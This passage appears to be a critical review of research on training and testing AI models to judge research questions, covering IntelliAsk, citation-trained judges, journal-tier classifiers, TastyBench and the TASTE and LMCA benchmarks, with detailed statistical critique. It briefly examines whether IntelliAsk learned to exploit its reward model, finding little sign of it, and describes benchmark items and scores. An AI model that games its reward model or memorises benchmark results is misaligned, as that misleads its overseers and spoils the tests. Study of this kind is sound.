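| IntelliAsk-32B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 55% |

Sharma and colleagues write in their July 2026 abstract that IntelliAsk's questions are more grounded, substantive and effortful than those of "strong baselines". The strongest model in the table, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, beat IntelliAsk on effort, grounding and total score. IntelliAsk's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is only 0.06. With about 100 questions from each model, the standard error of that difference would be roughly 0.10 to 0.17, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Human reviewers' questions scored more than twice as high as IntelliAsk's, but they had probably passed the filters that removed nine out of ten questions.

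The paper also describes IntelliAsk as relying least on the first page, but o3 relied on it less. Human reviewers used more words from the first page than o3, IntelliAsk or Gemini and still asked the best questions, so the measure is a poor indicator of quality except in extreme cases like Qwen2.5-32B.

IntelliAsk-32B was built on a newer model than Qwen2.5-32B, so the gap between 0.05 and 0.66 greatly exaggerates the effect of training. A separate test, in which people compared pairs of questions, provides better evidence. They preferred IntelliAsk-32B's questions to those of Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 81% to 96% of cases. Training evidently changed the model in a way the annotators liked. However, annotators who had helped build the model might have recognised its style. In addition, the short prompt given to all the models asked for one high-quality question without mentioning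 the criteria, which IntelliAsk had learned from its reward. Giving o3 the same criteria in its prompt would be an easy and informative comparison.

There is little sign that IntelliAsk learned to exploit mistakes in its reward model, IntelliReward. People gave its questions 0.66, slightly more than the 0.55 IntelliReward gave them, and both ranked it between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training raised IntelliReward's scores for effort from 0.05 to 0.23 and for grounding from 0.09 to 0.20, but the score for evidence barely changed, going from 0.13 to 0.12. IntelliAsk is also furthest behind human reviewers on evidence, in relative terms.

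### Gains on other benchmarks

Sharma and colleagues argue that learning to ask better questions improved the model's reasoning and writing in general. IntelliAsk-32B scored 68.3% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-32B. MuSR has 756 questions, so that gain is only about one and a half standard errors. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the score rose from 68.4% to 69.1%, a gain of one or two questions. Both models scored 90.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

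The writing results are more convincing. On WritingBench, the average score rose from 8.07 to 8.31 out of 10, and IntelliAsk scored higher on 29 of the 34 kinds of document listed. The largest gain was for research proposals, from 7.82 to 8.33. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance, but a language model does the scoring, and the gains may reflect IntelliAsk's style rather than better writing. To show that the questions caused the gains, the team would also need to train Qwen3-32B with a reward unrelated to questions and find that its writing improved less.

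### Diligence and insight

None of the three criteria measures whether an answer would matter. In one of the team's examples, GPT-5 pointed out that an equation seemed to subtract identical terms, asked whether the authors had meant a standard formula, and asked them to justify it if so. IntelliReward gave this question full marks. The question is excellent reviewing, but the answer might change only one line of the paper. The team's example of good grounding is a question about why the authors applied a technique to only three sets of a model's weights, something many readers would wonder about.

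The effort criterion comes closest to measuring insight. It rewards questions about a paper's unstated implications and resembles the upper levels of Bloom's taxonomy. The evidence and grounding criteria favor questions tied to the paper, which suits a reviewer but not someone looking for a new direction. A model trained on IntelliReward and then asked for research questions might well produce more of the narrow ones that the RQ-Bench experts disliked.

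An important question can still meet the criteria. A reviewer could begin the question about deliberate mistakes by citing a result, for example that admitted mistakes rose by 30% in the second experiment while accuracy stayed the same. The question would then meet all three criteria, and it would be better because it gave a reason for the suspicion. Criteria like these can improve an important question, but they can't be used to distinguish it from questions that are only diligent.

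Questions asked for other purposes need other criteria. *ALFA* (2025), a project that trains models to question patients, uses six attributes, including clarity and avoiding wording that could bias a diagnosis. Criteria for research questions would need to include significance, which grant reviewers find especially hard to agree on.

### Learning from authors' replies

Authors' replies to reviewers are a cheaper source of labels than expert ratings. In *RbtAct*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 75,542 ICLR reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. They used GPT-5 to sort the replies into five categories, from a completed revision to an evasive answer. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the comments and trained it further to prefer comments that had led to more revision. Experts rated the model's comments 3.46 out of 5 for how easily authors could act on them, the highest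 score of any model tested.

*GoodPoint* (2026) also checks whether a comment was valid, so that a mistaken one earns no credit. *ActReview* (2026) improves the training examples by having a language model rewrite each comment to suggest a concrete revision, using the authors' reply as a guide. Human checkers accepted 84.8% of a sample of 500.

These labels measure what authors were willing to change, which isn't the same as what mattered. Authors will often revise a paper to add one more comparison, but when a reviewer points out that their whole project rests on a false assumption, they are more likely to defend it. Wu and colleagues compared only comments on the same aspect of the same paper, so their model couldn't score well just by commenting on typos instead of theory. Within each aspect, though, an easy request would still tend to rank above a serious objection.

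### Questions that readers expect an answer to

Linguists who study how people read have a measure closer to significance, called salience. In *Inquisitive Question Generation for High Level Text Comprehension* (2020), raters judged whether the rest of an article should answer a reader's question. *Which questions should I answer?* (Wu, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as salient if answering it would greatly improve a reader's understanding of the text. Linguistics students rated the salience of 1,766 questions about news articles and talks, and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

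Salient questions were also more likely to have an answer later in the same text, with a correlation of 0.65. The same students rated both qualities, which may have inflated that figure. A small model was fine-tuned on the salience ratings, and its scores on new questions correlated with the students' at 0.62. GPT-4's correlation was at most 0.42, and it gave too many high scores. A model can evidently learn to judge salience from a modest number of examples.

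But writers answer a question later in the text partly because they expect readers to ask it. Salience in this sense therefore favours predictable questions over insightful ones. It also measures a question's importance to one text rather than to a field.

*Multimodal QUD* (Wu, Rudman and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to figures in scientific papers. GPT-4o drafted questions that a figure might raise, and the papers' authors rated 708 of them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on questions for which the authors had found the figure useful and the answer acceptable. On new papers, the share of its questions judged salient rose from 56.7% to 62.2%, and the share that couldn't be answered from the figure and caption alone rose from 45.6% to 53.3%.

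This is weak evidence that imitation succeeded. The percentages are consistent with a test of 90 questions per model. If so, the rise in salience comes from five questions and could easily be luck. The judge was GPT-5-mini, whose salience labels matched the authors' only 64% of the time. The authors considered about 90% of the questions salient, so labeling every question salient would have matched them about 90% of the time. GPT-5-mini also labeled only 51.1% of the reference questions for the new papers salient, a smaller share than for the questions the model produced before any training.

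## Training on citations and journal decisions

IntelliAsk trained its reward model on 572 questions that four people had rated. Citations and journal decisions provide many more judgements, because researchers and editors make them as part of their normal work. Two projects from March 2026 used these records to train models to judge research ideas, and one then trained a second model to propose ideas.

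### A judge trained on pairs of papers

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a paper's potential impact as its expected number of citations over all future years, and scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact. The paper calls its training method reinforcement learning from community feedback because the signal comes from a research community's citations rather than from paid ratings.

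They started with 2.1 million preprints posted by the end of 2024. Raw citation counts favour older papers and larger fields, so they paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates. They kept a pair if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count, so 26 citations against 18 was enough. This produced about 700,000 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

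The judge is a language model that reads both papers' titles and abstracts, reasons in writing, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. During reinforcement learning, it received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Tong and colleagues trained eight open models this way. In tests, they showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The test pairs also had wider citation gaps: one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The table shows the results for a judge based on Qwen3-30B.

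| Test pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same fields and period as the training data | 66.3% | 80.6% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR submissions, compared by review score | 76.8% | 87.7% |

On the first test, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.7%, and the best trained judge scored 83.7%. Training raised the smallest model's score from 7.0% to 72.1%, but much of that gain came from giving the same answer in both orders. Its initial score was far below the 25% expected from random guessing, which means it had mostly been choosing by position.

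The second row is the strongest evidence that the judge learned something general. The papers in that row appeared after the original model was released, so their citation counts can't have been in that model's training data. However, Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, when the papers were at most 11 months old, so this test measures early attention.

The ICLR result is less impressive than it looks. Tong and colleagues dropped the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, then paired papers from the top tenth of each year's submissions with papers from the bottom tenth. The median gap between their scores was 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. A judge could do well on such pairs and still not help with the borderline papers on which the NeurIPS committees disagreed.

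To test how judges perform on fields they weren't trained on, the team trained other judges only on computer science papers. The Qwen3-30B version improved from 59.4% to 65.8% on physics but fell from 70.5% to 63.9% on mathematics. A judge based on Qwen2.5-32B improved by at least 17 points on both. Some of what predicts citations in computer science seems to apply to other fields, though how much depends on the model. The gain on biology was nine of 160 pairs, which could be chance, and the training data for that test already included some quantitative biology.

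One printed explanation shows what the judge learned to look for. The judge correctly chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, partly because optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer in a field where data methods change often. This is a sensible way to predict citations, since people cite tools they can reuse, but it doesn't help much in telling whether either paper asked a good question. The abstracts also report results, so the judge can't separate a good question from a good answer.

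### A model trained to propose what the judge prefers

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller of their two Qwen3 judges as a reward model. They gave a second model, Scientific Thinker, the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and asked for a follow-up idea, also written as a title and abstract. It wrote eight ideas for each paper. The judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Training used 4,000 papers.

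The trained 4-billion-parameter model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 76.5% of the time, and the 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. On papers published after the training period, the figures were 76.0% and 83.0%. Each figure comes from 200 comparisons.

The only judges in these contests were GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They voted on which of the two "papers" would get more citations if both appeared at the same time. The reward model had been given the same question, in the same words, during training. Tong and colleagues defend the vote on the grounds that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But that accuracy may not carry over to these abstracts, which describe work nobody has done. In the Stanford study, reviewers rated model-written ideas much lower after people had carried them out.

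The team also ran a control in which the reward model was not trained on citations. The larger Scientific Thinker then won 73.0% of its contests. If 50% means no improvement, the control produced 23 of the 31.5 points gained with the trained reward model. On later papers, it produced 20.5 of 33 points. Training the reward model on citations probably helped, because the remaining 8.5 and 12.5 points are more than chance would usually produce. But most of the improvement came from learning to write ideas that language models predict people will cite.

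Field size may also affect the reward. The papers in each training pair came from the same subfield, but the eight ideas that follow from one paper may belong to different ones. If one idea stays in a small subfield and another moves to a larger one, where papers get more citations, a judge that predicts citations accurately should rank the second idea higher. A model trained on those rankings would learn to move towards popular topics.

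### Journals sorted into tiers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the authors' networks and the journal's prestige, and aren't available to a reviewer deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. They trained models on journals' decisions instead, using the "institutional trace", their term for the record of what a field published and where.

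Gong and colleagues sorted 19 management journals into four tiers, which they called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. They used a language model to turn each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the authors and the journal. They fine-tuned four models on 4,479 pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier, and tested them on 120 new pitches, 30 from each tier. Guessing at random on this test is right 25% of the time, and so is giving every pitch the same label.

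| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 leading general-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 | 38.8% |
| 48 journal editors and editorial board members, average | 36.2% |
| The same experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 59.2% |

The other three fine-tuned models scored between 55.0% and 58.3%. The team repeated the training in seven more social sciences, without human judges, and the best model's score in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The fine-tuned models' confidence was also a useful sign of when to trust them. Across the eight fields, their accuracy averaged 94.6% on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident.

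Reinforcement learning worked less well here than imitation, the reverse of the IntelliAsk result. A model rewarded for reasoning its way to the right tier reached only 40.3%. The difference may be due to the examples the models imitated. IntelliAsk's were whole questions, made up mostly of ordinary phrasing, whereas each management example ends in a single label, which was all the model had to learn in fine-tuning.

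The general-purpose models scored low mostly because of how they used the labels. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches at a time and asked which was better, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, although it had named the correct tier for only 31.0% of pitches. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% on pairs before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards. The untrained models could already tell higher-tier pitches from lower-tier ones fairly well, and much of what fine-tuning taught them was where the boundaries between tiers lay.

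### The comparison with experts

Each expert rated eight pitches, so a pitch received only 3.2 ratings on average. The experts' vote was tied on 31 of the 120 pitches. Gong and colleagues dropped these, and the experts got 37 of the remaining 89 right. The fine-tuned models were scored on all 120. A tie is a sign of a difficult case, so dropping ties probably helped the experts and doesn't explain the models' lead.

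The task favoured the models. Experts rated the quality of the research idea, while their ratings were scored against where the finished article had appeared. The rubric linked each grade to a class of journal, but excellent data can get a weak idea into a leading journal, and a badly done study can leave a strong idea in a minor one. An expert who graded the idea correctly in either case would be marked wrong. The models had also been trained on thousands of pitches labelled with the answers.

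Scoring by exact tier also put the experts at a disadvantage. Their agreement on exact tiers was close to chance (a kappa of 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it was 0.31 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They shared some sense of which pitches were better but, like the general-purpose models, drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. A fairer test would have the experts compare pitches in pairs.

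The models' successes also seem unrelated to the experts'. The experts named the right tier for 41.6% of the 89 pitches, and at least one of the two groups, the experts or a pair of fine-tuned models, did so for 77.5%. If the models were right on 60.8% of these pitches, as they were on the full set, both groups must have been right on about 24.9%. That is close to the 25.3% (0.416 × 0.608) expected if their successes were unrelated. If the models were simply better at seeing the quality that experts see, we would expect them to do especially well on the pitches that the experts got right.

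The trained models may instead have learned to recognise journals. *Leadership Quarterly* is in the third tier and *Strategic Management Journal* in the first, so a model could improve its score by labelling pitches about leadership as fair and those about corporate strategy as exceptional. The sociology list includes tourism and hospitality journals, whose subjects are just as easy to recognise. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models score near chance, although these models have presumably read about journal rankings. Telling general-purpose models which classes of journal belonged to each tier didn't close the gap either. But those models had no labelled pitches to teach them what each journal tends to publish.

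Other tests don't rule out this explanation. When the team cut the pitches to 40 to 60 words, GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a pitch that short still reveals its topic. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Models trained on management and tested on the other seven fields averaged between 32% and 38%, so most of what they had learned was specific to management. Leaving some journals out of the training and testing the models on their articles would help settle this. A model should still do well on those articles if it had learned to judge ideas, but much worse if it had learned to recognise journals.

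### Predicting how fast citations arrive

*TastyBench*, an earlier test released in December 2025, produced a much less encouraging result than either project. It asked models to predict citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. *TastyBench* started with papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models that had at least 20 citations. It kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by average citations per month over their first 15 months.

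A language model summarized the technical approach in each abstract in one paragraph, leaving out the results. Other models then compared these paragraphs in pairs, and the developers used the comparisons to produce a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, whether they were told to pick the project to pursue or the one that would gather citations faster. Longer summaries, available for 25 of the papers, helped little. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real ranking.

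The developers conclude that these models don't have superhuman research taste, but they don't claim that the models are worse than people, because no people took the test. They also suspect that citation velocity is a flawed measure, because it favours practical improvements that other researchers can adopt quickly, which may have little to do with how much a paper changes anyone's understanding.

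TastyBench and Tong's study can both be right, because Tong's test was much easier. Tong and colleagues tested only pairs of papers with large citation gaps, while TastyBench ranked every paper in a narrow group, all of which had attracted some attention. Suppose a judge's impressions correlate at 0.50 with the logarithm of citations across a whole field. Under the usual assumptions, the judge will pick the more cited of two papers 79% of the time when they differ by two standard deviations on that scale, but only 54% of the time when they differ by a quarter of one.

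If citations in that group vary half as much as in the whole field, the judge's correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.28, according to the formula for restricted ranges. With 38 papers, a judge with no ability would have a correlation between about −0.32 and 0.32 in 95% of tests, so the test could easily fail to distinguish the better judge from one with no ability.

Another difference is that Tong's judges read full abstracts, including the results, whereas TastyBench tried to remove the results. TastyBench is closer to the real task, because someone choosing a research question has no results yet and is often comparing several reasonable options on one topic. But its 38 papers are too few to measure how well models do this.

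### How well citations stand in for quality

The main advantage of citations is that many people contribute to them. Averaging three reviewers' scores still leaves a noisy result, but when a paper has 30 citations, 30 groups of authors have decided it was worth mentioning. If each group were as reliable as one NeurIPS reviewer (0.32) and they decided independently, their combined reliability would be about 0.93. They also decided after seeing the work, and often after trying to use it.

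The ICLR result is some evidence that citations reflect more than popularity. Tong's judges were not trained on review scores, but training them to predict citations made them better at predicting which papers reviewers had preferred. Citations and reviews must therefore both reflect something visible in an abstract. It could be the importance of the work, or something less interesting, such as clear writing.

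Decisions to cite a paper aren't really independent, however. Authors find papers through other papers' reference lists, so early citations lead to more. Fashion also affects everyone in a field at once, and averaging doesn't reduce shared errors.

A scientist's fame also raises citations, though perhaps less than people assume. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) found that after biomedical researchers won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, citations to papers they had already published rose compared with similar papers by other scientists. The increase was small and short-lived, but larger for papers whose quality was uncertain. Hiding authors' names from a judge, as Tong and colleagues did, doesn't remove this effect from the labels, so the judge can still learn to favour the topics that famous laboratories work on.

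The delay in citations is a more serious problem for anyone looking for unusual questions. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan examined research articles published in 2001 and counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers gathered citations slowly at first but were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1% in the long run. Suppose one paper gets 60 citations in its first two years and 20 later, while another gets 15 and then 300. A judge trained on two-year counts will learn to rate the first higher.

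Journal tiers don't have this delay, since an editor decides before any citations arrive. But the same study found that novel papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, a measure of how often people cite a journal's recent articles. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work, and they cite Boudreau and colleagues' finding of a penalty for very novel proposals. Citations and journal tiers therefore both undervalue novel work, so combining them wouldn't correct the error.

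Citation records and journal decisions don't cover questions that nobody pursued, so a neglected question can't appear in the training data as a good example. It may even resemble the bad examples, because the few papers near it came from a small and unfashionable area. Matching by subfield reduces this problem for small areas that have some papers, but it doesn't help with a question that has no papers.

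Developers could wait longer before counting citations, perhaps ten years, which would give novel papers time to be recognised and better show which ones lasted. But the model would then learn from the questions of a decade ago, and older records are less useful for training. When Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on management articles from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7% on the 2025 pitches, compared with 58.3% after training on recent articles. It labelled about 50% more pitches as exceptional than it should have, apparently because the standard for the top journals had risen since 2020.

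## Expert judgement of AI safety proposals and arguments

Citations and journal decisions are little help in judging research on the risks of AI systems that nobody has built yet. Expert opinion is the obvious substitute, but experts often disagree when they rate research. Two projects from 2026 tried to collect expert judgements of AI safety work that were consistent enough to test models against. TASTE covers research proposals, and LMCA covers arguments.

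### Three proposals for each question

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often a model picks the proposal that an experienced safety researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 was given 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which fellows spend four months on a safety project, and inferred questions that could have motivated them. The team kept 45 questions, including some it had written itself. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic filtering reduced these to three. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, which the team thought raised their quality but made them less novel.

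Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the resulting 135 proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time researcher). For each question, they also reported weak, medium or strong confidence in their ratings. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes of reading and four minutes of discussion per proposal.

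Two pairs discussed each question separately, so Baig and colleagues could compare a researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Agreement across pairs would not rise merely because partners had talked each other into the same opinion. The table shows how often preferences matched across pairs for proposals that answered the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
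|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

At first, the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Under the usual assumptions, that implies a reliability of about 0.1 for one researcher's score, compared with 0.32 for one NeurIPS reviewer. The proposals were probably harder to tell apart than conference submissions, since one model had written them all and the weakest had already been removed.

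Discussion seems mainly to have made researchers' confidence more informative. Before discussion, researchers with strong confidence agreed with the others only slightly more often than those with weak confidence. Afterwards, the gap was 22 percentage points, and agreement reached 68% for strong-confidence preferences. Overall agreement didn't rise, going from 53% to 49%. Confidence may have become more informative because researchers have good reason to feel surer when a partner has read a proposal the same way, and less sure when the partner raises an unexpected objection.

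However, the sample is small enough that the rise from 59% to 68% among strong-confidence preferences could easily be luck, and one researcher, whose own agreement rose by only 2 points, made more than half of the comparisons behind the 68%. Comparisons between proposals written for different questions give better evidence. Among strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 79% after.

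Simply averaging partners' original scores didn't help. It gave 57% agreement, so the conversations probably added something that arithmetic couldn't.

### How the 77% was estimated

The benchmark keeps only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion and that had a gap of at least two points. Of 353 preferences between proposals for the same question, 65 met the first condition and 19 met both. To get more, the team also compared proposals for different questions when the same researcher had scored both, which added 147 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

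For many of these pairs, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues simulated a second opinion. They drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair and checked whether the higher score went to the proposal the label favoured. Suppose the label comes from a researcher who scored one proposal 4 and another 2. If a second researcher gave the first proposal a 3 and a third gave the other a 2, that counts as agreement, even if neither read both. After leaving out seven pairs that produced only ties, they found 77% agreement.

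This method treats a harsh rater's low score as a low opinion of the proposal, so it probably understates agreement. In a summary of the work, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement when they count only researchers who scored both proposals, but that figure covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Excluding the four most frequent proposals, however, lowers the estimate to about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs. The team also used the same ratings to choose the filters and to measure agreement among the pairs that passed them, which tends to make agreement look higher than it would be in new data.

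Filtering also discards most of the decisions that researchers find difficult. Only 19 of the 353 same-question preferences (about 5%) survived. A research group has usually dropped the obviously weak ideas already and has to choose between two proposals that would both score 3. A model could do well on TASTE and still be no help with that choice. The filters may also remove unusual proposals, if researchers tend to be unsure about them.

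They also favour the opinions of confident people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and three together supplied 79, so a model could score well by predicting the preferences of three people. Other researchers' agreement with the labels suggests that those preferences aren't purely personal.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 summarised the recorded discussions and assigned one main cause to each of 129 disagreements.

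| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weighing of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question | 5% |
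| Other | 19% |

A second reading or a short conversation can correct a misreading. Clearer writing would fix confusing text, and a literature search would find unknown earlier work. These three causes account for 32% of the disagreements, so better procedures could remove a good share of them.

When researchers expect different results from an experiment, they can't tell who is wrong by reading more carefully. Someone has to run the experiment, and forecasts written beforehand would then show whose expectations were better. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow areas, where their expectations should be better informed.

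No experiment can settle how much novelty is worth compared with tractability. In one discussion, two researchers disagreed about a simple first experiment. One preferred it because later work could build on it, while the other thought it only did what the question had asked for. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings. If a benchmark treats one researcher's preference as the correct answer, a model loses a point for weighing these qualities differently, just as it does for misreading the proposal.

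### How the models did

The team tested 19 models released up to July 2026, so the scores don't cover the strongest current ones. In the standard test, a model read the researchers' rubric and two proposals, then predicted which proposal a particular anonymous researcher had scored higher. Fable 5 was right most often (60%), Gemini 3.1 Pro was right least often (41%), and the average was 52%. The 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 models guessed independently at random on 92 pairs, the best would score about the same. The table shows five of the models.

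| Model | Standard test | Asked for its own opinion | Pairs from different questions | Pairs from the same question | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 62% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48% | 47% | 49% | 28% | 50% |

Small changes to the test altered the ranking. Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 when the models were asked for their own opinion instead of a prediction. When the models also saw examples of the researchers' earlier ratings, Kimi K3 reached 66% but Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models' written explanations suggest that they used the examples to work out which techniques a researcher liked, but the benchmark is meant to test a different kind of judgement.

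The best sign of real ability is that Fable 5 improved with more reasoning. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both formats. Without the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and researchers an estimated 70%, so the gap may be smaller than the 17 points between their headline scores of 60% and 77%.

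Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points. The team averaged over both orders, which cancels the bias, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score lower.

When both proposals answered the same question, the five models were right 29% of the time on average, well below chance. The rubric tells judges to assume that every proposal answers its question well enough and to concentrate on its content. In 42% of their verdicts on these pairs, the models still relied mainly on how well the proposals answered the question. Hiding the question raised their average accuracy to 47%, so it removed a harmful bias but left the models near chance. There are only 18 such pairs, but all five models improved.

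The models may have preferred the more literal answers, which researchers tend to find unoriginal. In a separate test, the same five models rated which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83) and hardly at all with their novelty ratings (−0.22 to 0.12). The researchers' preferences correlated more with the models' novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51) than with the models' importance ratings (0.07 to 0.23).

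Under the usual assumptions, always choosing the proposal a model rated more novel would have been right 65% to 72% of the time, more often than any model in the standard test. A few proposals that appear in many pairs could have produced this pattern by chance. It also seems to conflict with RQ-Bench, where models' judgements of non-obviousness were nearly unrelated to experts'. But RQ-Bench compared human questions with a model's, while one model wrote all the TASTE proposals, so differences in authorship couldn't mislead the judges there. It would be easy to try asking a model about novelty separately on new pairs.

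### Discussion and time

Readers objected that the researchers had discussed their ratings while the models had not. The developers replied that giving a model more reasoning effort is a more principled use of extra compute than having it imitate a discussion. But they accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their ratings.

The researchers' initial ratings support the objection. Before the discussions, even strong-confidence preferences with a two-point gap matched other researchers' scores only 59% of the time when the proposals came from different questions. The comparison with the benchmark is rough because the pairs were different, but it gives little reason to think that a researcher working alone would beat Fable 5.

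Another reader argued that neither the researchers nor the models had given a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The causes of disagreement fit this argument, because people who are short of time are more likely to misread a proposal or miss earlier work. Extra time should reduce those errors, but it wouldn't make researchers value novelty equally, so it's unclear how much more agreement a full day would produce.

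### Two proposals in a real competition

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues submitted two model-written proposals to the first selection round for the Fellows Program, where they competed with proposals from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. One ranked last and the other ranked 37th out of 74. The people choosing didn't know that a model had written any of the proposals, and nobody noticed.

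The team had generated 40 proposals with an earlier system, picked the best two by hand and lightly edited their style. The result therefore shows what a model could do with help from people who already had research taste. Baig and colleagues attribute the result partly to hurried reviewing and partly to models' ability to write good proposals. Two submissions are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

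A larger comparison was even less informative because the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time. They preferred model-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time, but ratings this noisy would produce a nearly even split even if one group of proposals were much better. These researchers did not discuss their ratings or report their confidence.

### Rating arguments instead of proposals

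In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) study conceptual questions, which no experiment or proof can settle, such as whether a moral theory is right or whether a plan for controlling AI makes sense. They tried to reduce disagreement by asking experts an easier question: whether a particular argument damages a particular case for a conclusion. They argue that people can often agree on this even when they disagree about the conclusion itself.

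Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), now contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts, each of which defends a position. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and other researchers rated some of them too. The rubric has seven scores, each from 0 to 1:

- Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the argument refutes those claims.
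- Correctness is the share of the argument that is true.
- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can tell what the argument means.
- Dead weight is the share that contributes nothing.
- Single issue is whether the argument sticks to one point.
- Overall is how good the argument is, all things considered.

Multiplying an argument's centrality by its strength gives a measure of how much it refutes the whole position. For example, if a quarter of the position depends on a claim, an argument that completely refutes that claim gets 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Raters start the overall score from this product, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. Insight has only a small influence. In the rubric's example, insight and good writing together might raise a middling argument from 0.5 to 0.6.

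One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this reply overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only states what someone believes. Another critic points out that the second premise contains the moral claim, since calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral ones. The experts gave this reply 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first reply 0.9, apparently because it sounds like a well-known objection.

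Cooper and colleagues measured agreement in an earlier version of the dataset by the average error between two sets of ratings. Half of the error comes from the overall score and most of the rest from centrality times strength, correctness and clarity. On 209 arguments, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on average, while those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.208. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses the same measure to test models as raters on 747 of the arguments.

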